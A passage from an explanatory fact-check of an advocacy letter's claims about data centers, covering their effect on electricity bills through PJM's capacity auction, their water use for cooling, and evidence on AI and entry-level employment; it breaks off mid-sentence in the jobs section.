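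The main problem for the claim that data centers drove the increase is that two-thirds of the rise in the household index came in 2022, when natural gas was expensive. Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues (2026) report in *Caught in the Current*, a study of electricity prices by the research firm Rhodium Group, that gas prices doubled between the summers of 2021 and 2022. They point to industry's recovery from the pandemic, a cold winter that had depleted stored gas, rising exports of liquefied gas, and Europe's search for replacements after Russia invaded Ukraine. Gas plants often set the wholesale price of electricity, so utilities' costs soon rose too. When a fire shut an export terminal in Texas in June 2022, gas meant for export stayed in the country, and domestic prices fell 40 percent in under a month.

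Data centers were also growing in those years, but ChatGPT, which set off the generative AI boom that the letter blames, was not released until late November 2022. The best-documented way data centers have raised bills, through PJM's capacity market, did not affect customers until June 2025. The price in that market fell from 2021 to 2024.

### How a large customer changes everyone's price

Retail electricity prices cover the cost of generating power, sending it over long-distance transmission lines and delivering it through local wires, plus other costs such as storm repairs and state energy programs. A state commission decides which of a regulated utility's costs are reasonable and how much profit the utility may earn on its investments, then sets prices that should bring in that total. In some states, including Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Maryland, the local utility mainly runs the wires,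 and the power comes from a wholesale market.

Some of these costs are fixed in any given year. A utility must pay for its plants and wires however much electricity it sells. Others, mainly fuel, rise with use. If F is the fixed cost for the year, Q the number of kilowatt-hours sold and v the variable cost of each one, then:

average price = F/Q + v.

A hypothetical utility has $600 million a year in fixed costs, sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year and pays 5 cents in variable costs for each. Its average price is 11 cents per kilowatt-hour, made up of 6 cents for fixed costs and 5 cents for variable costs. A new data center then adds 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year, equal to a constant load of about 114 MW. If the existing plants and wires have enough spare capacity to serve it, the same $600 million is spread over 11 billion kilowatt-hours, and the average price falls to about 10.5 cents.

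If the utility has to build a plant and lines that cost another $150 million a year, the average price instead rises to about 11.8 cents. In this example, the price would stay the same if the added cost were $60 million a year, because the new customer would add as much fixed cost per kilowatt-hour as the utility already had. So a data center can lower prices on a grid with spare capacity and raise them on a grid without it.

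A large customer can also raise prices before anyone builds anything. Where utilities buy power in a wholesale market, additional demand raises the price of the existing supply for every buyer.

### What happened across the states

Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tested several possible causes of the change in average electricity price, after inflation, in each of the 48 contiguous states from 2019 to 2024. They used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each factor contributes when the others stay the same. The factors included growth in electricity use, rooftop solar, wind and solar farms, state renewable energy mandates, dependence on gas, and power cuts. The model's estimates were within half a cent of the actual price change in 38 states.

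Inflation-adjusted electricity prices tended to fall in the states where electricity use grew most and generally rose in states where it shrank. The estimates below are in cents per kilowatt-hour and cover 2019 to 2024, except the one for gas.

| Factor | Estimated effect on the average price |
|---|---|
| 10 percent growth in electricity use | −0.6 cents |
| Rooftop solar growing by 5 percentage points of electricity sales | +1.1 cents |
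| State mandates that required additional renewable supply | +0.4 cents |
| Dependence on gas, in the 10 most exposed states, 2021–2023 | +0.9 cents |
| Factors particular to California, mostly wildfire | +5.0 cents |

Rooftop solar is linked to higher prices partly because customers with panels buy less from the utility, which then recovers the cost of its wires from fewer kilowatt-hours. Wind and solar farms built without a state mandate had no discernible effect on prices. In California, regulators authorized the three large utilities to collect $27 billion in wildfire-related costs between 2019 and 2023. Storms mattered in other places, such as Maine, where the largest utility raised its storm charge from about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour in late 2020 to 1.8 cents in late 2024.

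Much of the growth in utilities' costs came from local distribution. Annual investment in it rose by roughly half from 2019 to 2023, often to replace old equipment. Wiser and colleagues think this is why higher electricity use helped hold down prices: utilities had to replace the equipment anyway, and those in states where use grew could spread the cost over more sales.

When Wiser and colleagues looked at residential prices alone, the benefit of growth shrank and was no longer statistically significant, which weakens the result as evidence about household bills. Businesses accounted for most of the growth, and utilities and regulators tended to divide costs in ways that favored large customers.

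Arithmetic may account for some of the difference. Businesses pay less per kilowatt-hour than households, so a state's average price falls when businesses buy a larger share of the power. If households pay 16 cents and businesses pay 8 cents, and each group buys half the electricity, the average is 12 cents. If business use then grows enough to raise total sales by 10 percent, the average drops to about 11.6 cents, even though no customer's price has changed.

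The study also measured growth in all electricity use, not just use by data centers. With 48 observations, it could test only a few factors at a time, and state averages can hide steep price increases at individual utilities. Companies may also choose to expand where power is cheap and plentiful, in which case low prices would be a cause of growth as well as a result. Wiser and colleagues argue that electricity use responds little to price within five years, so this should bias the results only slightly. But their data come from years when many grids had spare capacity, and they say it is unclear whether the pattern would hold if electricity use grew greatly nationwide.

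A Georgia Tech working paper comes closer to testing the effect of data centers themselves. According to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), by the energy consultancy E3, the paper found a small average increase in retail rates in a subset of US counties after the first data center arrived. E3 thinks more work is needed before anyone applies this result to today's much larger clusters.

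According to E3, newer work by the Berkeley Lab again found that growth in electricity use did not generally go with higher prices, except, this time, in the PJM region. In an April 2026 study, Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues likewise describe growth in electricity use as "not a major national driver to date outside PJM region." Their data run through 2025, when prices again rose faster than inflation. From 2019 to 2025, the average price for all customers rose almost 29 percent and the residential price 33 percent.

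Even in 2025, the causes differed by state. One of Maine's major utilities raised rates mainly to pay for storm recovery, and an Indiana utility raised them after investing $2 billion in power generation. Nevada's prices fell with the cost of fuel. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues attribute the increases in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Maryland, Ohio and Illinois to PJM's capacity prices.

### How PJM's capacity auction works

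Power plants earn most of their money by selling electricity. PJM also pays them for capacity, which is a commitment to be available when demand peaks. It buys capacity for one "delivery year" at a time, from June through the following May, in these steps:

1. PJM forecasts the highest demand in the delivery year, including demand from data centers that do not yet exist, and adds a reserve. The aim is to have shortages on no more than one day in ten years.
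2. Plant owners offer capacity at a price per megawatt per day. PJM credits each plant only with the output it can rely on in a shortage. Customers who agree to cut their use at peak times can make offers too.
3. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and continues up the list until it has enough.
4. Every seller receives the price of the last accepted offer, known as the clearing price. Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction* quotes PJM's own description of this rule.
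5. PJM charges the cost to the utilities and other companies that supply retail customers, according to how much their customers use at the peak.

A small increase in demand can raise costs a great deal because PJM pays every plant the price of the most expensive one it needs. Suppose 95 plants of 1 MW each bid $30 a day, and five more bid $270. If PJM needs 95 MW, it pays each plant $30, or $2,850 a day in total. If it needs 100 MW, it pays each plant $270, or $27,000 in total. Demand has grown by about 5 percent, but the cost has risen more than ninefold. Most of the additional money goes to the 95 plants that bid $30.

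PJM's real prices rose about as steeply. From 2018/19 to 2024/25 the regional price ranged from $28.92 to $164.77, and was lowest in 2024/25. It rose to $269.92 in the next auction. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the prices and total charges below. The estimates in the last column come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets.

| Delivery year | Clearing price per MW-day | Total charges | Amount due to data centers |
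|---|---|---|---|
| 2021/22 | $140.00 | $9.3 billion | no estimate |
| 2022/23 | $50.00 | $3.9 billion | no estimate |
| 2023/24 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | no estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion (63%) |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion (45%) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion (40%) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion (38%) |

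The last three prices were the highest the rules allowed. PJM capped prices after an agreement with Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. Monitoring Analytics estimates that the 2027/28 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more without the cap, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

PJM's July 2026 capacity auction, for 2028/29, fell 6,831 MW short of its target even at the maximum price. The previous auction fell 6,516 MW short. Such shortfalls make blackouts more likely but not certain. High prices should attract new power plants, but the July auction brought in only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to existing ones. In *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), New Jersey's utility regulator attributes this to investors' uncertainty about how many data centers will be built and how PJM will change the rules.

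### How much of the price is due to data centers

Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of all capacity charges over the last four auctions, to data centers. To get such figures, the company reruns each auction without data centers in the demand forecast and compares the resulting charges with the real ones. The American Public Power Association calls these reruns sensitivity analyses, which test how much a result changes when one input changes.

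The forecast for 2025/26 included 7,927 MW of data center demand, equal to about 6 percent of the capacity PJM bought. Without that demand, the price would have been far lower, and the charges would have been 63 percent lower. The forecast for the 2028/29 auction included 21,470 MW of data center demand, but the estimated share of charges had fallen to 38 percent. This is probably mainly because the price cap limits how far data centers can push up the price but doesn't lower what customers would have paid without them.

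PJM's forecast of peak demand for 2027/28 was about 5,250 MW higher than its forecast for 2026/27, and PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 MW of the increase to data centers.

The monitor estimated how much less customers would have paid if PJM had no data centers at all. Its reruns remove existing data centers as well as planned ones, so the totals overstate what a halt on new construction could have saved. The reruns also leave plant owners' offers unchanged, although lower prices might have led some owners to close plants, which would have pushed prices back up. RTO Insider reports that Monitoring Analytics accepts that supply would have tightened eventually without data centers, but more slowly, leaving time to build.

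At the same time, PJM changed its auction rules to use a stricter method for crediting plants with capacity, starting with 2025/26. The capacity it bought fell from about 147,500 MW to 135,700 MW, even though the auction now also covered the territory of Dominion, a Virginia utility.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put most of the blame on PJM. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and data center industries. They rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that errors in it cost the region's 66 million residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their estimate and the monitor's can't simply be added together or set against each other, because both may count some of the same dollars. A stricter capacity target makes supply scarcer, so each additional data center raises the price more.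 Removing either cause alone could therefore have made the charges much lower.

### From a megawatt-day to a household bill

To turn a clearing price into a household's cost, one needs the household's share of the capacity. An average home uses about 1.2 kilowatts over the year and more on the hot afternoons when PJM's demand tends to peak. Assume that its supplier must buy 2 kilowatts of capacity for it. At the July 2026 price of $325 per megawatt-day, or $0.325 per kilowatt-day, the cost is:

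$0.325 × 2 kilowatts × 365 days ≈ $237 a year.

The same household would have cost its supplier about $21 in 2024/25 and $197 in 2025/26. If data centers caused 63 percent of the charge in 2025/26, their share was about $125, or a little over $10 a month. Their share for 2028/29 would be about $91, or between $7 and $8 a month. A household in a large house with electric heating or heavy air conditioning could pay twice as much.

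The monitor's wholesale power figures give a similar result. Monitoring Analytics estimates that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to PJM's wholesale cost in the first half of 2026 through the capacity market. That is about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly 6 percent of a typical residential price, and comes to $117 a year for a home that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours.

In the same six months, the total wholesale cost was $114.50 per megawatt-hour, 50 percent more than a year earlier. Capacity accounted for $13.22 of the $38.34 increase, and the electricity itself for $23.47. January was by far the most expensive month, at $191, and Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues list a storm that winter among those that disrupted gas supplies. The $11.11 in capacity charges that the monitor attributes to data centers accounts for less than a third of the increase. That figure excludes their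 effect on the price of electricity itself, which data centers raise in every hour they run.

Not every household pays these amounts in full or right away. Some suppliers own power plants or have fixed-price contracts, which protect their customers from part of the auction price. In several states, utilities buy power for households one or more years ahead, so a high auction price can take time to show up in bills.

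PJM's charges are also small at national scale. The $9.3 billion for 2025/26, spread over all the electricity sold in the United States, would come to about 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. A national average price can therefore hide most of a cost increase for customers in one region, so it makes sense to judge the letter's claim region by region.

### How utilities divide the cost

PJM runs only the wholesale market. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers* explains that the effect on households also depends on local utilities and state commissions. A utility sorts its customers into classes, typically residential, commercial and industrial, and the commission decides each class's share of each cost. A common method divides the cost of power plants and transmission lines according to each class's share of peak demand, the cost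 of fuel according to its total electricity use, and the cost of meters and billing according to its number of customers.

Splitting a utility's costs by share of peak demand can shift a data center's costs onto other customers, even though the method looks neutral. Suppose a utility has a peak of 1,000 MW, half from households and half from businesses. Its lines cost $200 million a year, so households pay $100 million. A data center then adds 250 MW, and connecting it requires new lines that cost another $100 million a year.

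| | Share of peak demand | Payment before | Payment after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households | 40% (was 50%) | $100 million | $120 million |
| Other businesses | 40% (was 50%) | $100 million | $120 million |
| Data center | 20% | none | $60 million |

The households' share of the costs has fallen, but they pay $20 million more because the data center pays only $60 million of the $100 million for the new lines it needed. If the lines had cost $25 million, households would have paid $90 million, $10 million less than before. Households' costs rise or fall depending on whether the data center costs more or less per megawatt than the existing system.

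Household electricity prices have risen faster than business prices. Wiser and colleagues attribute the gap to how utilities and regulators allocate costs. They leave the underlying reasons to future work, so their study doesn't show that data centers caused the gap. They also cite a 2025 warning by Martin and Peskoe that these allocation practices could favor large customers over small ones.

Data centers can also raise household bills through PJM's capacity auction, even if a commission assigns the cost of every new line and substation to the data centers. When they raise the clearing price, households pay more for the capacity they already used. Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that customers in PJM are also paying higher energy and transmission costs because of data centers. He thinks technology companies cannot keep their promise to protect other customers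 while everyone buys capacity in the same auction. Monitoring Analytics wants data centers to bring their own power or buy capacity separately, so its cost estimates support a remedy it favors.

Data centers may also raise bills less visibly, through equipment prices. According to Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues, planned data centers have contributed to a shortage of important grid equipment. As a result, even a utility that serves no data centers may pay more to replace an old transformer. Nobody seems to have measured how much this adds to bills.

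### What bills may do next

Wiser and colleagues noted that the Energy Information Administration projected in 2025 that retail electricity prices would soon rise faster than inflation, and prices did so that year. In PJM, auctions have already set the main capacity prices through May 2029, and halting construction now would not change them. All three remaining delivery years cleared between $325 and $334 per megawatt-day, so capacity should cause little further change in bills. Utility Dive reached the same conclusion about bills in June 2028, based on the July auction.

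PJM has not settled how much of the demand behind those prices will appear. Total electricity use in the region grew only 2.5 percent from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Customers are paying partly for data centers that PJM expects, some of which may open late or never. State consumer advocates and the market monitor warned of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs and want PJM to take data centers out of its forecast before it holds another auction (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

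The auction is scheduled for December 9, 2026. Consumer advocates from Maryland and four other states have asked federal regulators to postpone it, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). PJM and its board want to go ahead, arguing that price caps already protect customers and a delay would be disruptive.

Forecasts for the whole country are much less certain. Donohoo-Vallett and colleagues expect prices to keep rising significantly through about 2030 unless governments act together, and they see no major force that would lower them. Besides data centers, they cite new export terminals that will expose American gas buyers to world prices, expiring tax credits for wind and solar power, and old wires that utilities still have to replace. They call the demand from data centers "explosive but still mostly speculative," so it is hard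 to tell how much it will add to prices.

Too little demand could be as expensive for households as too much. The imaginary utility that spent $150 million a year on a plant and lines for a data center had an average price of 11.8 cents with the data center connected. If the developer cancels after the utility has built them, and the contract doesn't make the developer pay, the remaining customers must cover the whole cost. Their price would then be 12.5 cents, up from 11 cents before the project.

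## How much water do data centers use?

The letter overstates the water that data centers use for cooling. Its figure is roughly 10 to 18 times what Berkeley Lab's researchers projected for all US data centers in 2028. The signers have a stronger case locally, because a large site can need more water on a hot day than a town's water system can spare.

### Where the 18.5 million came from

The signers say that a tripling of data centers would take as much water as 18.5 million households use, "simply for cooling the computer servers." In *A No Brainer*, the fact sheet behind the letter, Food & Water Watch multiplied two estimates for AI servers in 2028:

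300 billion kilowatt-hours × 2.4 gallons per kilowatt-hour = 720 billion gallons a year.

As with electricity, the letter then attached a forecast for AI servers to a tripling of all data centers.

The group converted gallons into households using a standard for indoor water use that California agencies recommended in 2021. Its result implies about 107 gallons per household per day. The average American household uses about 300 gallons a day, including water for lawns and gardens, according to the EPA. At that rate, 720 billion gallons would supply only 6.6 million households. The press release from Food & Water Watch specified "indoor needs," but the letter did not. Estimates of indoor use also vary. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organization, equates 32 billion gallons with the indoor use of about 360,000 households, which implies more than twice as much water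 per household.

The 2.4-gallon figure is the bigger problem. Food & Water Watch took it from a preprint, *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which says data centers evaporate roughly 1 to 9 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of server energy. Nine liters is 2.4 gallons. According to the version published in 2025, the 1 liter is Google's worldwide average over a year, and the 9 liters comes from one large commercial data center in Arizona during the summer.

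The letter's figure therefore assumes that every AI server in the country uses water all year at the rate of one desert site in its hottest season. The fact sheet used the phrases "up to" and "as much as" to show that this was an upper limit, but the letter omitted them. The same calculation with Google's average gives 79 billion gallons, or about as much as 2 million households use indoors.

No large operator seems to average close to 9 liters. Li and colleagues list Microsoft's figures as 1.63 liters in Arizona, 0.55 across the United States and 0.14 in Virginia. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) compiles 2024 averages for five hyperscale operators and seven colocation providers, which rent data center space to others. They range from 0.06 to 1.36 liters. Nine liters also seems unusual on physical grounds. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes at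 least about 1.5 liters of water, so the Arizona site that used 9 liters was using around six times the minimum. A desert site that cools hot outdoor air, or often drains salty water from its equipment, will need more than the minimum, but few sites are like that.

### A more realistic total

Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US data centers consumed 66 billion liters (about 17 billion gallons) of water on site in 2023, three times the 2014 level. Dividing the 2023 total by the 176 TWh of electricity that data centers used gives about 0.375 liters per kilowatt-hour, close to the average of 0.36 they report.

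They had few meter readings, so they simulated nine types of cooling system with weather data from 965 stations across the country, then adjusted the results to fit the values that companies report. They expect the average to rise to between 0.45 and 0.48 liters per kilowatt-hour in 2028, partly because more servers will be liquid-cooled. Multiplying that by their electricity forecast of 325 to 580 TWh gives about 150 to 280 billion liters, or 40 to 74 billion gallons. Li and colleagues quote the same range on the first page of the preprint that supplied the 2.4 gallons.

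| Water for cooling | Billion gallons a year | Equivalent in households (indoor use, 107 gallons a day) |
|---|---|---|
| The letter | 720 | 18.5 million |
| Shehabi and colleagues, 2023 | 17 | 0.4 million |
| Triple the 2023 level | 52 | 1.3 million |
| Shehabi and colleagues, 2028 | 40–74 | 1.0–1.9 million |
| Han and colleagues, 2030 | 60–110 | 1.5–2.8 million |

The laboratory's estimate could be low. Its simulations assume that cooling systems work as designed, which Shehabi and colleagues say they rarely do. Some companies report much higher water use than the model estimates for one cooling system that is common at hyperscale sites. The 12 companies in Han and colleagues' sample together used about 0.49 liters of water per kilowatt-hour of total electricity in 2024, a third more than the laboratory's average for 2023. However, a single operator accounts for over half of that water.

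The electricity forecasts have also gone up. If data centers use the 649 TWh that Smith and colleagues project for 2030, they would use around 80 billion gallons of water at the laboratory's 2028 rates. Even the highest estimate in the table for 2030 is less than a sixth of the letter's figure of 720 billion gallons.

### Water used at power plants

So far this section has covered only direct use, the water a data center uses on its own site. Indirect use is mainly the water used to generate its electricity. Coal, gas and nuclear plants often evaporate water to cool the steam that drives their turbines, and water also evaporates from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Chip factories use water too, but data on them are too sparse for a national estimate.

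Shehabi and colleagues estimate that US data centers' indirect water use was nearly 800 billion liters in 2023, or 4.52 liters per kilowatt-hour. That was 12 times their direct use. Direct and indirect use together came to about 228 billion gallons that year. Tripling that gives 683 billion gallons, as much as 17.5 million households use indoors in a year.

That is very close to the letter's figure, but the match is a coincidence. The fact sheet's 720 billion gallons explicitly excludes water for power generation. The signers could have cited the federal laboratory if they had written that a tripling would take this much water for cooling and electricity combined.

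The larger total also depends heavily on including hydropower. In *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), the technology policy think tank ITIF objects that the laboratory counts evaporation from reservoirs, which is very high per kilowatt-hour and occurs in only a few regions. Without hydropower, ITIF puts consumption at about 0.47 gallons (1.8 liters) per kilowatt-hour, which would lower the tripled total to about 300 billion gallons, or as much as 7.8 million households use.

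It makes sense to leave out most of the water lost from reservoirs when judging new construction, because a reservoir loses about the same amount whether or not someone builds another data center. The water needed to meet new electricity demand depends on which power plants supply it, and wind and solar farms need very little.

### Withdrawal and consumption

Some published figures are far larger still, usually because they count withdrawal instead of consumption. Withdrawal is all the water a user takes from a river, aquifer or pipe. Consumption is the part that doesn't come back, mostly because it evaporates. American power plants withdraw an average of 43.8 liters per kilowatt-hour but consume only about 3.1, according to Li and colleagues. They return the rest, usually warmer, to the river or lake it came from.

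Food & Water Watch reports in its fact sheet that Google, Meta and Microsoft withdrew 580 billion gallons in 2022 for power and cooling, and compares this with the needs of 15 million households. Power plants probably returned most of that water. Ceres, a sustainability nonprofit, estimates that indirect use could grow by 4.1 to 7.6 trillion gallons by 2030, according to the trade publication Facilities Dive. At the laboratory's consumption rate, that growth would require 3,400 to 6,400 TWh of additional electricity. The whole country uses about 4,100 TWh, so Ceres must have counted withdrawals rather than consumption.

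The distinction between withdrawal and consumption can also help the signers' case. Data centers evaporate about 75 percent of the water they withdraw, while other customers of public water systems consume about 12 percent on average. Most of the water that goes down a household drain returns to a river through a treatment plant, and towns downstream can use it again. Han and colleagues project that data centers will account for 0.6 to 1.1 percent of withdrawals from public water systems in 2030, but 4 to 7 percent of consumption. Comparisons with household use therefore hide the fact that a gallon evaporated at a data center depletes a river basin more than a gallon run through a shower.

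### Trading water for electricity

Cooling a data center takes two steps. First, air or liquid carries heat away from the chips to a heat exchanger. This step consumes almost no water, even in liquid-cooled AI servers, because the same liquid keeps circulating in a closed loop. Then the building has to release the heat outdoors, and here operators have several options:

- **Cooling towers** evaporate water to carry off the heat. They use the most water and relatively little electricity. Operators have to keep adding fresh water, both to replace what evaporates and to flush out minerals.
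- **Outside air with evaporative assistance** needs no water in mild weather. On hot days, the system evaporates water to cool the incoming air.
- **Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers** use fans and refrigeration and evaporate no water, but they need more electricity, especially in hot weather.

A developer who advertises a "closed-loop" system may be describing only the first step of cooling, and a later step may evaporate water. Han and colleagues cite a technology company's AI data center under construction in Indiana. Its closed loop recirculates the same water, but the company has also secured 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling in peak heat.

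According to one technology company, evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand at its new Louisiana campuses by 25 to 35 percent when the grid is at its summer peak. The savings are smaller over a full year. A Nevada data center that relies mainly on non-evaporative cooling uses 6.4 to 10.2 percent more electricity for the same computing than another site run by the same company.

Li and colleagues warn that dry cooling could increase the overall strain on water, because power plants use water to generate the additional electricity. Whether it does depends on how much water a site would otherwise evaporate. If dry cooling raised electricity use by 8 percent at a site that uses 1.1 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour that reaches its servers, the site would need an additional 0.09 kilowatt-hours. Generating that electricity would take between 0.16 and 0.4 liters of water, depending on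 whether the estimate includes hydropower. A site that evaporates 1 liter per kilowatt-hour would still save water overall by switching to dry cooling, but one that evaporates 0.14 liters, Microsoft's average in Virginia, probably would not.

Dry cooling can still make sense for a town that is short of water, since the power plant may be in another river basin and usually doesn't draw on drinking water. But it adds to electricity demand on hot afternoons, when supplies are tightest. In PJM, demand at those hours helps determine what every customer pays for capacity, so a community that requires dry cooling may pass some of the cost to households elsewhere.

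### The hottest days

Water utilities must size their pipes, pumps and treatment plants for the day of highest demand, so a data center's peak use is a bigger difficulty for them than its annual total. A data center that evaporates water only in hot weather can have modest annual use but a very high peak. Han and colleagues found that data centers' water use on the peak day is often six times the daily average and sometimes more than ten times, a much wider swing than for homes and offices.

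A site that uses 73 million gallons a year averages 200,000 gallons a day. If its peak is ten times its average, the utility must be able to deliver 2 million gallons on the hottest day, perhaps during a drought. The usual efficiency measure, liters per kilowatt-hour over a year, does not measure peak demand, and operators rarely disclose it.

Han and colleagues estimated how much new capacity the whole industry would need. They combined low and high forecasts of growth in computing through 2030 with average water use from the 12 companies' sustainability reports, which cover about 86 percent of the country's hyperscale computing load but only 22 percent of the colocation load. They used government records, utility data and planning documents to estimate peak demand from average demand.

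If water use per kilowatt-hour stays at its 2024 level, data centers will need between 697 and 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030, which Han and colleagues value at $7 billion to $58 billion. New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. If water use per kilowatt-hour instead falls by 10 percent every year, which would nearly halve it by 2030, data centers will need 227 to 604 million gallons a day of new capacity.

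These are estimates of capacity, so they don't mean that data centers would use as much water as New York. In the first case, annual withdrawals would reach 80 to 150 billion gallons in 2030, an average of 220 to 410 million gallons a day. The national figure also adds up local peaks that may fall on different days, and no single utility has to meet the total. The range is wide because the peaks are uncertain and operators may choose dry cooling where water is scarce. Still, the reasoning holds for individual towns, where the shortages would occur.

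Most water utilities have little spare capacity. In 2006, when the EPA last surveyed spare treatment capacity nationwide, systems serving 10,001 to 50,000 people could treat an average of 0.84 million gallons a day beyond their peak demand, and those serving more than 500,000 people could treat an extra 9.41 million. Han and colleagues calculate that a data center with 100 MW of servers and evaporative cooling generally needs 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day at its peak, and possibly more than 5 million in a hot climate. One such data center could use all of a mid-sized town's spare capacity.

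Utilities can't bring in water from elsewhere as easily as electricity. The Indiana site may not run at full capacity until 2031, when a regional project is due to supply it with 8 million gallons a day. The project will add 25 million gallons a day in total and cost more than $1 billion, including wastewater treatment. Finding a new water source and bringing it into service can take 20 years or more.

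### Oregon, Arizona and other local cases

The best-known local dispute is in The Dalles, a small city in a dry part of Oregon, where Google has several data centers. They account for more than a quarter of the city's water consumption, and their use nearly tripled between 2017 and 2022, according to public records reported by The Oregonian and cited by Food & Water Watch. Google planned two more data centers there. The share is high partly because the city is small, and the same volume would be a very small share of Portland's consumption. But residents of The Dalles depend on their own water system, so the local share matters to them regardless of the national total.

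The amount of water a data center uses depends heavily on its location. At Microsoft's average rate in Arizona, servers drawing a steady 100 MW would evaporate about 377 million gallons a year, or roughly a million gallons a day, compared with 32 million gallons a year at the company's Virginia rate. Ceres found that data center growth could increase water stress in Phoenix by as much as 32 percent. Water stress measures demand against available supply, so that figure is not the share of the city's water that data centers would use.

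The World Resources Institute reports that two-thirds of the data centers that companies have built or begun developing since 2022 are, like those in Phoenix, in water-stressed areas. The Pacific Institute (2026), which researches water policy, finds that data centers use a small share of the nation's water but are spreading into water-scarce and rural areas.

Wetter places can also run short of water capacity. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, which could have used up the county's surplus. A representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water." In Virginia, according to one county's records, expanding supply to a data center project from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available for other development. It would also bring forward the water authority's search for new sources by decades.

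Official records can settle some of these disputes but not all. In one Wisconsin town, a developer's request for 1.2 million gallons a day led to water system improvements that cost the developer over $100 million. Early reports said the water was for cooling, but the company later said it was for fighting fires. The utility's annual report for 2024 shows that the town had less than 2 million gallons a day of capacity left, so the request would have taken at least 60 percent of it. The report doesn't settle what the water was for. If it was for fires, the data center would rarely draw that much, but the town would still have to keep the capacity in reserve.

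## Is AI destroying entry-level jobs, as the letter warns?

So far, AI is not destroying entry-level jobs on the scale the letter describes. Employers have cut back on hiring people in their early twenties for work that AI can do, such as programming and customer service, and AI is probably part of the reason. There is little sign of an effect on total employment. The letter's forecast runs to 2030, so it could still come true.

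Unlike the other four claims, this one concerns the software inside data centers, not the power and water the buildings use. Halting construction would affect entry-level jobs only indirectly, and the signers don't explain how.

### What Amodei predicted

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the forecast in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), published that May. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest. The figures are his own prediction, and the article includes no model or calculation to support them.

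Food & Water Watch changed Amodei's wording slightly, writing that AI could raise unemployment "by up to 20 percent." A 20 percent increase from today's rate of 4 percent would bring unemployment to only 4.8 percent, while a 20-percentage-point increase would bring it to 24 percent. Amodei's range of 10 to 20 percent lies between the two. In a labor force of about 171 million, that would mean 17 to 34 million unemployed, compared with about 7 million now.

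Amodei meant the forecast as a warning to a country he thought was not preparing. In the scenario Axios describes, AI companies keep improving their models while the government neither regulates them nor warns the public. Business leaders then realize, "almost overnight," how much they could save. They stop creating new positions and filling vacancies, then replace existing staff.

Amodei did not propose a halt. "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it," he told Axios, though he thought people could steer it. He suggested, among other things, a tax of perhaps 3 percent on the revenue companies earn each time someone uses a model. Anthropic benefits commercially when people believe its technology is powerful, but warning of mass unemployment also makes taxes and regulation more likely.

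Amodei repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). McCrory was describing AI's effects to date, so his claim doesn't contradict Amodei's forecast.

### Total employment

Unemployment fell to 4 percent in November 2026, according to Associated Press' *November jobs report* (2026). Part of the fall came from people leaving the labor force, which shrank by 178,000 (Xinhua, *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). The AP report also showed that employers cut 6,000 jobs, when economists had expected them to add 86,000. That loss is too small to distinguish from zero, because only monthly changes of about 122,000 or more are statistically significant in this survey.

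Job growth has been weak this year, averaging 71,000 jobs a month. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, growth slower than that would still keep unemployment from rising. White-collar work has not collapsed. In October, unemployment among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree was 2.6 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Professional and business services, which include law, accounting and consulting, had added 269,000 jobs in a year.

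Economists have also compared occupations by their "AI exposure," an estimate of how many of a job's tasks AI could do. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a 2026 review of the research from a Stanford University policy institute, reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were already putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed group.

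### People starting their careers

The clearest evidence for the signers comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, a payroll company. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, the number of 22-to-25-year-olds in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10 percent. The two exposed groups therefore ended up about 19 percent below where they would have been if they had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The firms mostly hired fewer young people and did not lay off more of them, which resembles the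 early part of the sequence Axios described.

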